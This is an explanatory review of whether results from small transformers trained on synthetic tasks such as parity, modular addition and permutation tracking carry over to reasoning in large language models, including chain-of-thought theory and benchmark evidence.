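# How well findings on synthetic algorithmic tasks transfer to reasoning in large language models

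## What are synthetic algorithmic tasks, and what would it mean for a result on them to transfer?

A synthetic algorithmic task is a problem for which a program generates the instances and a known algorithm computes the correct answers. Researchers train small neural networks on such tasks, and prove theorems about them, to find out how large language models reason. A large language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Nearly all large language models, and most of the small networks, use a design called the transformer.

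A toy result is a finding from a small network trained on a synthetic task, or a theorem about such a task. It transfers if it also holds in large models after ordinary pretraining, the long first stage of training on varied text. The small and large networks share a design, which gives some reason to expect transfer. But they differ in almost everything else, from the number of layers to how numbers are input, and a toy result can depend on any of these differences.

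### Three tasks

Parity is the task of deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. The string 1011 contains three, so its parity is 1. The usual method keeps a single bit, which starts at 0 and flips at every one. For 1011, the bit goes 1, 1, 0, 1. Because it needs only one bit, parity is the simplest example of state tracking, which means keeping the current value of something through a sequence of updates. Changing any one digit changes the answer, so a network that overlooks a single digit does no better than guessing on random strings. Experimenters often train networks on short strings and test them on longer ones to measure length generalisation.

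Addition modulo 113 works like a clock with 113 hours, where the count returns to zero whenever it reaches 113. For example, 60 + 70 = 130, which leaves a remainder of 17. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to output the remainder from inputs of the form "a b =". Only 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs exist, so they could train on 30 per cent of them, about 3,800, and test on all the rest.

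The third task, 3SUM, asks whether any three numbers in a list sum to zero. In the list −5, 1, 3, 4 the answer is yes, because −5 + 1 + 4 = 0. The number of triples grows roughly with the cube of the list's length, from 4 in a list of four numbers to 220 in a list of twelve. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) used a version in which each item is a short row of digits, and items are added digit by digit modulo 10, with no carrying. One of the paper's instances is 01, 10, 73, 27. The answer is "true", because 73 + 27 gives 90, and 90 + 10 gives 00.

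None of the six pair sums depends on another, so a machine with enough parts can compute them all at once. A computation's serial depth is the number of steps that must happen in sequence because each needs the previous result. 3SUM has a small serial depth. So does parity, despite the step-by-step method above, because a circuit can count all the ones in parallel and check whether the total is odd. For some other state-tracking problems, such as following the order of five cups through a long series of shuffles, nobody knows a similar shortcut.

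### How a transformer produces an answer

Before a transformer processes text, a tokeniser splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention first moves information between positions. At every position, the network computes weights over the tokens up to that point and adds a weighted mixture of information from them to the current vector. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then transforms each vector separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write these two steps as additions in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying the internals of networks. If x stands for the vectors entering a layer, attention produces y = x + Attention(x), and the MLP then produces z = y + MLP(y).

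Each part of the network only adds its output to the vector already at a position, so that vector is always the original token vector plus the sum of all contributions so far. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and they can examine what each part contributed to it.

After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model picks its next token from those scores. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass, and it yields one output token. The number of layers doesn't grow with the length of the question, so a single forward pass can perform only a fixed number of serial steps. Theorists describe this limit using TC0, the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve with majority gates, which output 1 when most of their inputs are 1. Pfau and colleagues build on a proof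 that whatever a standard transformer computes in one forward pass is in TC0. Parity is in this class, but theorists believe that tracking the shuffled cups is not.

Chain of thought (CoT) is the practice of letting a model write intermediate steps before its answer. Each written token becomes input for the next forward pass, so one pass can build on the result of another, and the available serial depth grows with the length of the text. In a no-CoT test, the model must answer immediately. A filler-token test is an intermediate case in which the experimenter places tokens such as dots or counting numbers between the question and the answer. These tokens are the same for every question, so they carry no information about the problem. They give the network extra positions for parallel computation but add no serial depth, and a transformer with any polynomial number of them remains within TC0.

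The logit lens, a tool used throughout this field to look inside a network, takes a vector from the residual stream midway through the network and applies the final matrix to it, as if the computation had stopped there. The top-scoring token is sometimes an intermediate result, such as a partial sum. Barez and colleagues warn that vectors in the middle of a network may have a different format from the one the final matrix fits, and that even a clear reading shows only that the information is present, not that later layers use it.

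Activation patching tests whether a network uses the information in its activations. Suppose a network adds modulo 113 and gives 17 for 60 + 70 and 27 for 60 + 80. The researcher runs the second problem, copies the vector from one layer and position, and inserts it at the same place in a run of the first. If the answer changes from 17 to 27, the copied vector carried the information about the second number that the network needed to compute the answer. A common measure is the share of the gap between the two runs' outputs that the patch closes, which ranges from near 0 when the patch has no effect to near 1 when it closes almost the whole gap. A patch with no effect is weaker evidence, because a transformer can hold the same information in several places.

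### Why researchers use such tasks, and what they conclude

Synthetic tasks are attractive partly because they are convenient. A program can generate unlimited new instances, and the known algorithm can check each answer and, if needed, each intermediate step. The experimenter also knows exactly what data the network was trained on. With a model trained on a large part of the internet, it is hard to rule out that the test puzzle, or one much like it, was in the training text.

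*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) makes the fullest argument for synthetic tasks on grounds of cost and noise. Academic groups that train on real text can typically manage models of about 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) on 100 billion tokens. Allen-Zhu found that at this scale, changing the random start or the order of the data can shift benchmark accuracy by 2 to 4 per cent, as much as many of the improvements these groups hope to detect. The models also guess at very simple two-step questions. For example, one test gives the birth years of three people, says that each of three others was born in the same year as one of them, and asks for the others' birth years. On well-chosen synthetic tasks, networks the size of GPT-2 small (about 124 million parameters) learn multi-step retrieval reliably enough for researchers to compare designs.

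Small networks can also sometimes be explained completely. Nanda and colleagues found that their one-layer network places numbers on circles and adds them by rotation, using five frequencies. When they deleted all the other frequency components from the network's output scores, its error fell by 70 per cent. Explanations of large models are seldom nearly as complete.

From such work researchers draw conclusions of four kinds, and each is exposed to different risks on the way to a large model.

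- **Limits: what a model cannot do.** A theorem about all transformers of fixed depth covers the largest ones too. Its weak point is relevance, since it concerns inputs that grow without bound, and a model with a hundred layers may cope with every length that anyone needs. An experiment in which a small network fails to learn a task is weaker evidence, because the network might have been able to represent a solution that training did not find.
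- **Algorithms: how a model solves the task.** The rotation method for modular addition is an example. The dissection proves that training can produce this algorithm, but a network with other data or more layers may arrive at a different one.
- **Learning: how skill develops over training.** Here belongs grokking, a jump in accuracy on unseen examples long after the network has fitted its training examples. So does the finding of *Limits of Transformer Language Models on Learning to Compose Algorithms* (2024) that a task composed of several sub-tasks took more training examples than all its sub-tasks together. Such claims depend heavily on the mixture and repetition of the data.
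- **Designs: which architecture or training method works best.** Allen-Zhu, for instance, proposes "Canon layers", which blend the vector of each token with those of its neighbours, on the strength of synthetic comparisons. A claim like this can survive a change of scale even if every accuracy figure changes, so long as the better design stays ahead.

### What is different in a large model

The most obvious difference between these networks and large language models is size. The modular addition network had one layer, and the 3SUM network had four layers and 34 million parameters. Large language models have dozens of layers and billions of parameters or more. More layers allow more serial steps, so a task that a four-layer network can't do may be easy for one with eighty layers. A larger network also has room for several mechanisms that do the same job in parallel, which makes it harder to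 say that it uses the single algorithm found in the toy model.

The training data also differs. A toy network usually learns one task, while pretraining mixes thousands of skills in the same stream of text. Ordinary text is also full of statistical cues that let a model reach the right answer without going through the steps. A careful experimenter can remove these shortcuts from a synthetic task, so a network may learn the full algorithm there because no easier method works.

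Synthetic tasks and large language models differ in how the input is tokenised. In Nanda and colleagues' experiment, each number from 0 to 112 was one token. Pfau and colleagues fed in the digits of each item as ready-made vectors, because ordinary digit tokens would have required longer inputs and, by their estimate, two to four times the computation. A large language model's tokeniser may turn the string 1011 into a single token or split it into "101" and "1", and the model then has to recover the digits before it can count them.

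The number of passes over the data differs by orders of magnitude. Nanda and colleagues made 40,000 passes over the same 3,800 or so pairs. Pfau and colleagues made 5 passes over ten million examples in the runs with filler tokens or chain of thought, and 25 in the runs without. Developers of large models train them on most of the text only once or a few times. Any toy result that depends on long repetition needs a separate argument before it counts as strong evidence about pretraining.

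Finally, most current large models go through reinforcement learning after pretraining, in which they attempt problems, often with long written reasoning, and training strengthens whatever led to reward. The classic toy experiments don't include this stage. According to Allen-Zhu, it makes designs harder to compare, because a gain might come from pretraining, the reinforcement learning, chance or the design itself.

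### Three grades of transfer

Saying that a result transfers can mean any of three claims, each stronger than the last. The weakest is *occurrence*, meaning that the phenomenon seen in the toy model also appears in large models. The second is *mechanism*, meaning that it appears under the same conditions and for the same internal reason. The strongest is *magnitude*, meaning that the toy result predicts how large the effect will be.

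With filler tokens, occurrence transfers if a large model also answers some questions better when a row of dots precedes the answer. For the mechanism to transfer, the gain would have to appear after comparable training and on problems that split into independent parts, as 3SUM does. Patching would also have to show that the positions of the dots hold partial results that the answer depends on. For the magnitude to transfer, someone would have to predict the large model's uplift (its gain in accuracy over the plain no-CoT condition) from the small network's accuracy at each list length.

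Each grade of transfer needs different evidence. Accuracy scores can establish occurrence but not mechanism, since two networks can show the same curve for unrelated reasons. Establishing a mechanism requires an intervention such as patching, because decoding information from a network's activations does not show that the network uses it. A claim about magnitude is convincing only if the prediction came before the measurement. For a claim about limits, occurrence means that the large model also fails, and mechanism means that it fails for the stated reason, such as a shortage of serial depth, rather than because the tokeniser garbled the input.

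Many toy results describe what happens given certain data or a certain kind of problem, so a large model's failure to show the effect is evidence against such a result only if those conditions were present. Pfau and colleagues raised this issue about early tests of filler tokens in commercial models, where it was unclear whether filler could help with the kinds of questions used.

### The dispute over toy models

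Allen-Zhu defends synthetic tasks by analogy with physics, where frictionless planes and vacuum chambers reveal laws that everyday conditions obscure. The analogy works for isolating a factor but is weaker for prediction. A physicist can add friction back into the equation, but nobody has an equation for what happens to a skill when its training examples make up a tiny share of trillions of tokens. Allen-Zhu's better argument is that preliminary runs with models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, on 1 to 2 trillion tokens of real text, closely matched the synthetic findings about Canon layers. That result supports claims about designs, but does not by itself support claims about algorithms or limits.

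Research on what models represent has also produced a method and a finding that transferred from small models to a large one. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, recount how researchers first extracted "features", directions in a network's internal space that correspond to concepts, from small toy models, and later found millions of them in Claude 3 Sonnet, a large commercial model. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and to pictures of it. As a causal test, the researchers forced that feature to ten times its normal maximum, and the model said that it was the bridge. But the small models had learned from ordinary text, so this case shows that results can transfer to a larger model without testing whether they transfer from artificial problems to natural language.

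Critics worry mainly about that second jump. Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Opening the Black Box*, a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, that reliance on toy models and synthetic data limits how far current findings generalise. Their main example is grokking as a route to multi-step reasoning, for which most of the evidence comes from small models trained from scratch on artificial facts. They want causal tests in realistic settings, where spurious cues make it hard to tell a true reasoning mechanism from a robust shortcut.

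Researchers who run these experiments describe similar limits in their own work. Nanda and colleagues note that larger models use more and larger circuits to solve much harder tasks, that their analysis of the network took much manual effort, and that their progress measures are specific to small networks on one particular problem. *Limits of Transformer Language Models on Learning to Compose Algorithms* says its tasks allow full control and have few confounding factors, but calls them "a rather limited collection of benchmarks" and suggests adding more natural ones.

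Even supporters of synthetic tasks disagree about which ones deserve trust. Allen-Zhu rejects copying as too shallow, and rejects the addition of long numbers because a model can use a calculator program instead and because errors mostly reflect too little training data. (Meta's Llama3-70B, for example, got 452,352 + 547,647 wrong.) Allen-Zhu also advises against relying on length generalisation, because results can vary considerably with the random seed and the order of training examples. Much of the experimental work on parity consists of length-generalisation tests.

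## Do the limits found with parity and state tracking hold in large models?

The limits hold in part. The relative difficulty of state-tracking tasks for large language models roughly matches what theory and experiments on small networks predict. But the models also fail at lengths where no theorem rules out success, and the same model can solve a problem in one wording but only guess when it is reworded. The usual explanation, a shortage of serial depth, accounts for less of this than much of the literature implies.

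### Why parity is hard in a single forward pass

Attention takes weighted averages, so one digit of a long string has little effect on its output. Suppose an attention head (one of several attention units that work side by side in a layer) weights all n digits equally. Its output is then the share of ones, k/n. Flipping one digit always reverses the parity, but it moves that share by only 1/n, which is 0.1 for a string of ten digits and 0.001 for a string of a thousand. The later layers must tell k/n from (k + 1)/n for every k, so their output has to switch between even and odd n times as the share of ones rises from 0 to 1. Longer strings therefore require sharper changes in output. A network with fixed weights has a limit on how sharply its output can change, so it fails beyond some length unless some component magnifies tiny differences. Michael Hahn published an argument of this kind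 in 2020.

The relevant property is sensitivity, the number of positions where changing the symbol would change the answer. For parity, that is every position in every string. Checking whether a string has more ones than zeros is much easier, since no single flip changes the answer when, for example, 700 of 1,000 digits are ones. Checking whether a string contains any ones is easier still, because a single flip matters only if the string has at most one 1.

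An attention head can put nearly all its weight on one position instead of averaging over many. Theorists study an idealised version, hard attention, that always puts all its weight on one position, which makes parity harder to compute. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) recounts a proof that fixed-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can simulate any hard-attention transformer. The problems that such circuits can solve at polynomial size form the class AC0, and mathematicians proved in the 1980s that parity lies outside it. If attention may average over all the positions that tie for the highest score, the upper bound rises to TC0, whose majority gates can count. A transformer needs averaging to compute parity at every length, even though averaging also makes each digit's contribution very small.

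### Representing parity and learning it

Whether a transformer can represent parity at all lengths depends on how precisely it stores numbers. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) gives an explicit eight-layer construction that works on strings of every length. Heads that average over the whole string record how often each symbol occurs, the next layers find the remainder when the count is divided by 2 (or any fixed prime), and MLP layers complete the calculation. The network needs more bits per number as the string grows, because it must distinguish k/n, the frequency of a symbol that occurs k times in a string of length n, from (k + 1)/n. With a fixed number of bits, ordinary softmax attention cannot compute parity at every length, even if it computes its weighted sums at higher precision. But the number of bits needed grows only with the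 logarithm of the length, on the order of ten for a thousand digits and twenty for a million, so precision is not much of an obstacle for strings that anyone would type into a prompt.

Learning parity is a separate problem, and the steep swings make it hard. Training changes the weights in small steps, but where the correct function swings hundreds of times, even a small change to a weight shifts the swings and turns right answers into wrong ones. The settings that compute parity on long strings therefore occupy narrow regions among all possible settings, and training from a random start is unlikely to reach one. Michael Hahn and Mark Rofin analysed this difficulty in 2024, and the paper that introduces the StateBench benchmark cites them for the finding that transformers struggle to learn highly sensitive functions.

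So a large model with different training data could in principle learn parity where a small one fails.

### Parity accuracy in pretrained models

The open models tested so far show little sign of having learned to compute parity without written reasoning. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, gave models random strings of 5 to 100 digits and asked whether a given digit occurred an even or an odd number of times. When the models had to answer at once, Qwen3-8B scored 49.6 per cent and Qwen3-32B, four times the size, scored 46.8. On 500 test questions, neither score differs meaningfully from the 50 per cent expected from guessing. With written reasoning switched on, the scores rose to 76.5 and 80.9 per cent.

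Xu and colleagues read too much into the near-random scores when they take them as support for earlier findings on what transformers can express. The strings had at most 100 digits, and the construction above needs eight layers, while Qwen3-32B has 64. The scores fit better with the view that the model never learned a circuit for parity in pretraining, presumably because such a circuit does little to help predict ordinary text. The averages also don't show how the model did on short strings. If the lengths were spread evenly, a model that solved every string of up to ten digits and guessed on the rest would score only about 53 per cent.

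Limited capacity doesn't explain the errors that remain with written reasoning either. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older and smaller model, reached 98.3 per cent after reinforcement learning on a set of tasks that included parity, with reasoning about a quarter as long as that of Qwen3-32B. In one of the longer transcripts, Qwen3-32B dropped a 7 while copying out a string of 14 digits, and got the right count only because it then went through the digits position by position.

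### Permutations of five objects

Five cups can be in 120 different orders, while parity has only two possible values, and theorists suspect that a single forward pass faces a real barrier in tracking the order. Finding the result of a long sequence of reorderings of five objects is called the "S5 word problem". *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) gives an example with objects A to E. The permutation 42315 moves the first object to place four, the second to place two, and so on, which gives DBCAE. Applying 12534 to that row gives DBAEC.

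A circuit can do this faster by combining moves in parallel, because permutations can be grouped freely. The product of four moves, for example, is the product of the first two combined with the product of the last two. Each round combines neighbouring pairs, which halves the sequence, so 1,000 moves take ten rounds and the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the length. This places the problem in NC1, the class of problems that circuits of polynomial size and logarithmic depth can solve with two-input gates. NC1 contains everything in TC0, where the depth must stay constant.

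In 1986 David Barrington proved that any problem in NC1 can be rewritten as a sequence of permutations of five objects. A fixed-depth threshold circuit for the five cups would therefore yield one for every problem in NC1, making TC0 and NC1 the same class. Since standard transformers stay within TC0 in one forward pass, they cannot solve the S5 word problem at all lengths if TC0 and NC1 differ. This barrier does not exist for three or four objects because their permutations, unlike those of five, break down into a series of counting steps modulo 2 or 3, each much like parity. Groups with this property are called soluble.

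Most theorists believe that TC0 and NC1 differ, but nobody has proved it. According to *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (June 2026), proving that some explicit problem needs more than polynomial size in TC0 remains a central open problem, and strong lower bounds are missing even for threshold circuits of depth three. The permutation result in the StateBench paper, from November, still assumes that the two classes differ.

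Even if they are right, the pairing method needs only 16 rounds for 64,000 moves, and a model with dozens of layers may be able to carry out that many.

### What the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changed

In October 2026, an algorithm from OpenAI, and soon another from Anthropic, refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), a widely trusted assumption of complexity theory. ETH is about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula made of three-part clauses. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026) states it as the claim that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn) for some constant c above zero, where n is the number of variables. The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH), a more demanding claim about formulas with longer clauses, implies ETH, so it is also false.

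The new algorithms are only slightly faster than exponential time. Their exponent is of the order of n·log log n/√(log n), which grows more slowly than n but faster than n^c for any c < 1. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that an older, weaker hypothesis from 1990 remains plausible, and that many lower bounds still hold under it with a slightly smaller exponent.

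For transformers, the refutation of SETH affects only results about running time. *Subquadratic Algorithms and Hardness for Attention with Any Temperature* (Gupta et al., 2026) showed under SETH that computing attention over n tokens takes close to n² steps, even when the vectors are very short. Without SETH, that argument no longer establishes the bound. *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension* (Huang and Chen, 2026), published after the refutation, states a quadratic bound under a different assumption, the Orthogonal Vectors Hypothesis, which is roughly that finding two perpendicular vectors in a large collection takes quadratic time. SETH implies this hypothesis, so the refutation removes a major argument for it, but the hypothesis could still be true.

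The limits on parity and permutations don't depend on any of this. The proof that AC0 circuits cannot compute parity needs no unproven assumptions, and neither does the proof of the TC0 bound on a forward pass. The result on five cups does assume that TC0 and NC1 differ, but that is a claim about circuit depth, and a faster algorithm for 3-SAT would not give a shallow circuit for permutations.

Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every assignment on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. So although the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) was false, the algorithm that refuted it will never speed up a computation in practice. Similarly, a limit on transformers may be true even if no model in use ever reaches it.

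### How trained networks track permutations

Li and colleagues examined which method networks learn in practice. They trained or fine-tuned transformers of various sizes and pretraining histories to output the current order after every move, and worked out in advance what patterns four possible algorithms would produce in the network's internal activations. A network that simulates the moves one by one would handle one move per layer. A fully parallel network would finish within a fixed number of layers, however many moves there were. A network that combines neighbours in pairs would hold the product of the last two moves after one layer, the last four after two, and the last eight after three.

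To tell these apart, they used activation patching. They changed the first move in a sequence, then restored the original activations at one layer, starting from the first position and covering progressively more positions. If the network works in pairs, the stretch needed to recover the original answer doubles with every layer. They also trained simple classifiers to read the final order from the activations at each layer.

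The researchers found two mechanisms. Some networks combined neighbours in pairs, as described. Others first computed whether the whole sequence amounted to an even or an odd number of swaps, which rules out half of the possible orders, and then used a pairing process to work out which of the remaining orders was correct. The researchers found no sign of move-by-move simulation or of the fully parallel method. The mechanism a network learned varied from run to run, although an extra training task could steer it towards either one. Networks of the second type sometimes did much worse on long sequences because they had trouble carrying out the pairing step reliably.

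Parity probably served as the easy shortcut because a few layers are enough to compute it at the lengths used in training, and its sensitivity to every input bit becomes a bigger problem as length grows.

Before researchers found the pairing method in trained models, theorists had used it to prove what transformers of logarithmic depth can do. Li and colleagues found it in pretrained models too, but only after fine-tuning them on permutations. They suggest that language models may follow stories, code and games in the same way. Nobody has yet shown that a large model uses the method on ordinary text.

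### StateBench

Most earlier tests used either parity or the five cups and skipped the cases in between. The StateBench paper sorts state tracking into four tiers by how a variable can change. In the table, sensitivity is the typical share of steps at which changing a variable's value could alter the final result.

| Tier | What happens to a variable | Example | Circuit class | Median sensitivity |
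|---|---|---|---|---|
| r-trivial | gets a value once and keeps it | `let x = 4` | AC0 | 0.08 |
| aperiodic | gets a new value that replaces the old one | `x = 4`, later `x = 2` | AC0 | 0.08 |
| soluble | changes by an amount added to itself | `x = x + 5` | TC0 | 0.76 |
| general finite | takes or swaps values with another variable | `(x, y) = (y, x)` | NC1 | 0.75 |

Parity belongs to the soluble tier because it is the update `x = x + 1` with a counter that goes from 1 back to 0. In the aperiodic tier, only the last value written to each variable matters, while in the upper two tiers almost every step matters.

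The benchmark's problems have 2 to 16 main variables and between 8 and 64,000 assignments. The researchers first generate a problem of the hardest tier, then make the other three versions by changing its assignments. In one version, they replace each copy from another variable with an addition that gives the same value. In another, they replace each copy with the value itself. For the easiest tier, they replace every assignment with the variable's initial value. All four versions have the same number of variables and the same assignment positions, so differences in accuracy between tiers do not come from differences in length.

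To test the theory, the researchers trained networks of 275 million parameters from scratch on problems with 8 to 256 assignments and tested them on problems up to 250 times as long. Transformers learned the two easiest tiers at the lengths seen in training. Beyond those lengths, transformers without position information got worse immediately, while those with rotary position embeddings, a common way of encoding word order, held up until about ten times the training length. On the general finite tier, transformers did not fully learn even the training lengths. Recurrent networks, which designers have promoted partly because of such tasks, did much better.

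The tiers ranked in difficulty as predicted, but the trained transformers failed on long sequences even in the easiest tier, the r-trivial problems. In theory, a single attention head can solve the basic r-trivial problem at any length, since it only has to check whether a certain symbol has appeared. Within the hardest tier, problems with higher sensitivity were harder. Training on problems in order of increasing sensitivity helped only the transformers with rotary embeddings, and only a little.

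### Open pretrained models

The researchers also tested models trained on ordinary text, including the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 and a version of it with recurrent layers. The task was to choose the correct final state from five candidates, so guessing gives 20 per cent. On r-trivial problems, all models did well except the smallest transformer, which fell to chance beyond its pretraining length. On aperiodic problems, the 7-billion-parameter models reached only about 90 per cent, and accuracy fell as the problems grew, even at lengths covered in pretraining. On general finite problems, every model scored at chance at every length.

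No theorem implies that the last result has to be so poor. The shortest problems have about ten assignments, which the pairing method could handle in four rounds. Adding recurrent layers that can in theory solve the whole tier made no difference. As with parity, the models' design allows a method that they seem not to have learned in pretraining.

Accuracy depended heavily on wording. The researchers wrote each problem in six formats, including program code, spreadsheet instructions, people moving between rooms and cubes changing colour. In the easiest format, modelled on a long-context test called RULER, the text assigns "special magic numbers" to various words and later reassigns them. Small models solved r-trivial problems almost perfectly in this format but were close to chance when the same problems concerned spreadsheet cells. Larger models also coped with longer sequences in the RULER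 format. The accuracies given above are each model's best result over the six formats, so they overstate how well the models usually do. A theorem about circuits applies equally to all six formats, so a large model's failure in only one of them is little evidence about serial depth.

### Frontier models

A harder version of the test required four commercial models (Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna) to produce the final state themselves. All four did well on r-trivial and aperiodic problems. On soluble and general finite problems, their accuracy fell as the input grew and reached chance, which is near zero in this version, somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. Judging by the typical length of an assignment in the benchmark, this is very roughly 400 to 2,500 updates.

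The break in performance came between the aperiodic and the soluble tier. Median sensitivity jumps from 0.08 to 0.76 there, and theorists place the limit for softmax attention with realistic precision at the same point. If a shortage of serial depth were the cause, the break should have come one step higher, between the soluble and the general finite tier, where TC0 ends. Sensitivity, the property that makes parity hard to learn, therefore predicts where these models fail better than the contrast between TC0 and NC1 does. It is also relevant beyond synthetic tasks. When the researchers measured the sensitivity of short Python functions from CruxEval, a test of code understanding, they found one cluster with very low values and another with very high ones.

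The paper calls the four models reasoning models but does not report whether they could write out steps before answering, which affects how to interpret the result. If they answered immediately, the result shows the predicted weakness of a single forward pass in models far larger than those in the toy experiments. If they reasoned in writing, the limit on a single forward pass no longer applies to the whole computation, and simple slips are the more likely cause. A model that carries out each update correctly 99.9 per cent of the time completes 1,000 updates without an error only 37 per cent of the time. The next overwrite erases most such errors on an aperiodic problem, but nearly all of them reach the final answer on a soluble one.

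## Does chain of thought help large models where the theory says it should?

Chain of thought does mostly help large models where the theory says it should. It helps a great deal on mathematics and other problems in which each step needs the result of the last, but makes little difference on questions about facts or common sense. The theorems suggest this pattern, but they don't imply it for prompts of any realistic length. The gains could come from extra serial depth or from easier learning, and ordinary benchmarks are poor at distinguishing these explanations.

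### What written steps add to a forward pass

Each token the model writes becomes input for the next forward pass, so it carries a result from the last layer back to the first.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. They showed that a transformer with a small, fixed number of layers can compute any circuit of T logic gates, each with at most two inputs, by writing T tokens, one per gate. This holds however deep the circuit is. The vector that encodes each position stores the next gate's type and the locations of its inputs. Attention fetches those inputs, the MLP applies the gate, and the model writes the result as a 0 or a 1 for later gates to use.

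How much a transformer gains from chain of thought depends on how many steps it writes. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) derives the gains for an input of n tokens. If the number of steps is proportional to n, the model can simulate any finite automaton, a machine that reads its input once and is always in one of a fixed set of states. Tracking the five cups is one such task. If the number of steps can grow as any polynomial in n, the model can solve exactly the problems that a conventional computer can solve in polynomial time.

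Chain of thought adds almost nothing to what a transformer can compute if the number of steps grows only logarithmically with the input length n. For example, if the model writes a 0 or a 1 at each of ten steps, there are only 1,024 possible sequences, so a shallow circuit can check all of them in parallel and keep the consistent one. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), which collects current results, therefore places softmax transformers with so few steps inside TC0. Merrill and Sabharwal could not name a concrete reasoning problem that a logarithmic number of steps would help with.

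Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, had already shown a similar gain for arithmetic. Transformers of constant size can solve basic arithmetic problems step by step but, if the usual conjectures of complexity theory hold, can't give the answers directly. Most claims that written steps are necessary depend on the same conjectures, while the claims that they are sufficient need no conjecture but idealise the network. Merrill and Sabharwal, for example, assume attention that averages evenly over the top-scoring positions and slightly altered normalisation. All of these results show only that suitable weights exist, not that training finds them.

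### Parity with a running total

The string 10110100 contains four ones, so its parity is 0. A model that keeps a running total writes one new digit per step:

| Digit read | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total written | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A direct answer would require an output that switches eight times as the count of ones rises. Writing out the running total replaces that with eight easier steps, each involving only the last total and the next digit of the string. The new total is 1 if these two digits differ and 0 if they match. Their average can only be 0, ½ or 1, and the correct outputs for those values are 0, 1 and 0. Each step therefore needs only two switches, even for a string of a thousand digits.

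The model still has to find the right digit at every step, but the steps no longer get harder as the string gets longer.

Parity doesn't need the extra serial depth that written steps provide, since it is in TC0 and an eight-layer network can represent it at any length. If written steps help with parity, it must be mainly by making it easier to learn.

### Why the steps make learning easier

*Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) studies a harder version in which only some of the digits count. The network is trained on random strings of d digits, each labelled with the parity of the digits in the same k positions, and must learn from the examples which positions these are. If 32 of 64 positions count, there are nearly two billion billion candidate sets.

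Training on the labels alone gives almost no guidance. Any two different candidate sets give the same parity on exactly half of all strings, so a guess wrong by one position is no better than a guess wrong by twenty. The gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the weights, is therefore nearly the same whichever set is correct, and a little noise hides the difference.

Kim and Suzuki then split the task into a tree. The lowest level gives the parities of pairs of digits, the next level combines those results in pairs, and so on up to the answer. If training also rewards correct intermediate parities, the network can find each pair separately. There are only 2,016 possible pairs among 64 digits, and the parity of the right pair always matches its label, while the parities of the others match half the time. They proved that a one-layer transformer can learn the whole task in a single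 weight update if training supplies the correct earlier steps at each point, a practice called teacher forcing.

Their experiments, with 100,000 examples of 64 digits, showed how much the last condition matters. Training on final answers failed completely when the answer depended on 32 of the digits, and adding layers didn't help. Training on the intermediate parities also failed if the network had to build on its own earlier outputs, because errors low in the tree corrupted everything above them. Training on the parities worked with teacher forcing, or with a filter that blocked any step based on uninformative earlier ones.

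The set-up favours the network, because Kim and Suzuki fixed the MLP in advance to turn the average of two digits into their parity. Training only had to find which positions to read. Their negative result also applies only to learners that use noisy, averaged gradients, whereas an algorithm that solves linear equations finds the right positions from roughly d examples. Still, ordinary pretraining resembles the favourable case in one respect, because a model trained on a worked solution predicts each token from the true preceding text, which is teacher forcing.

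For parity over the whole string, Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, derived an upper bound on the error that grows linearly with length if the model writes its steps and exponentially if it doesn't. The bound applies to an idealised learner that finds small weights whose exact values matter little, and it doesn't prove that the true error grows exponentially. Their experiments with small networks do suggest that long parities are hard to learn without written steps, because the most complex functions they could get a network to learn in one pass were built from parities of five digits.

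Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, extended such guarantees to problems thought to lie beyond TC0. They proved that gradient descent can teach a one-layer transformer to track permutations of five objects using a written chain of thought. How well the skill extends to longer problems depends on the task. If exactly one action leads from any given state to any other, training on short problems carries over to much longer ones. In the cup task, many different shuffles move a cup from place two to place four, so irrelevant lines of the prompt draw attention away from the relevant one, and the network can only solve problems up to a constant factor longer than those it was trained on. Training it repeatedly on its own solutions, with the length doubling each round, largely removed this limit.

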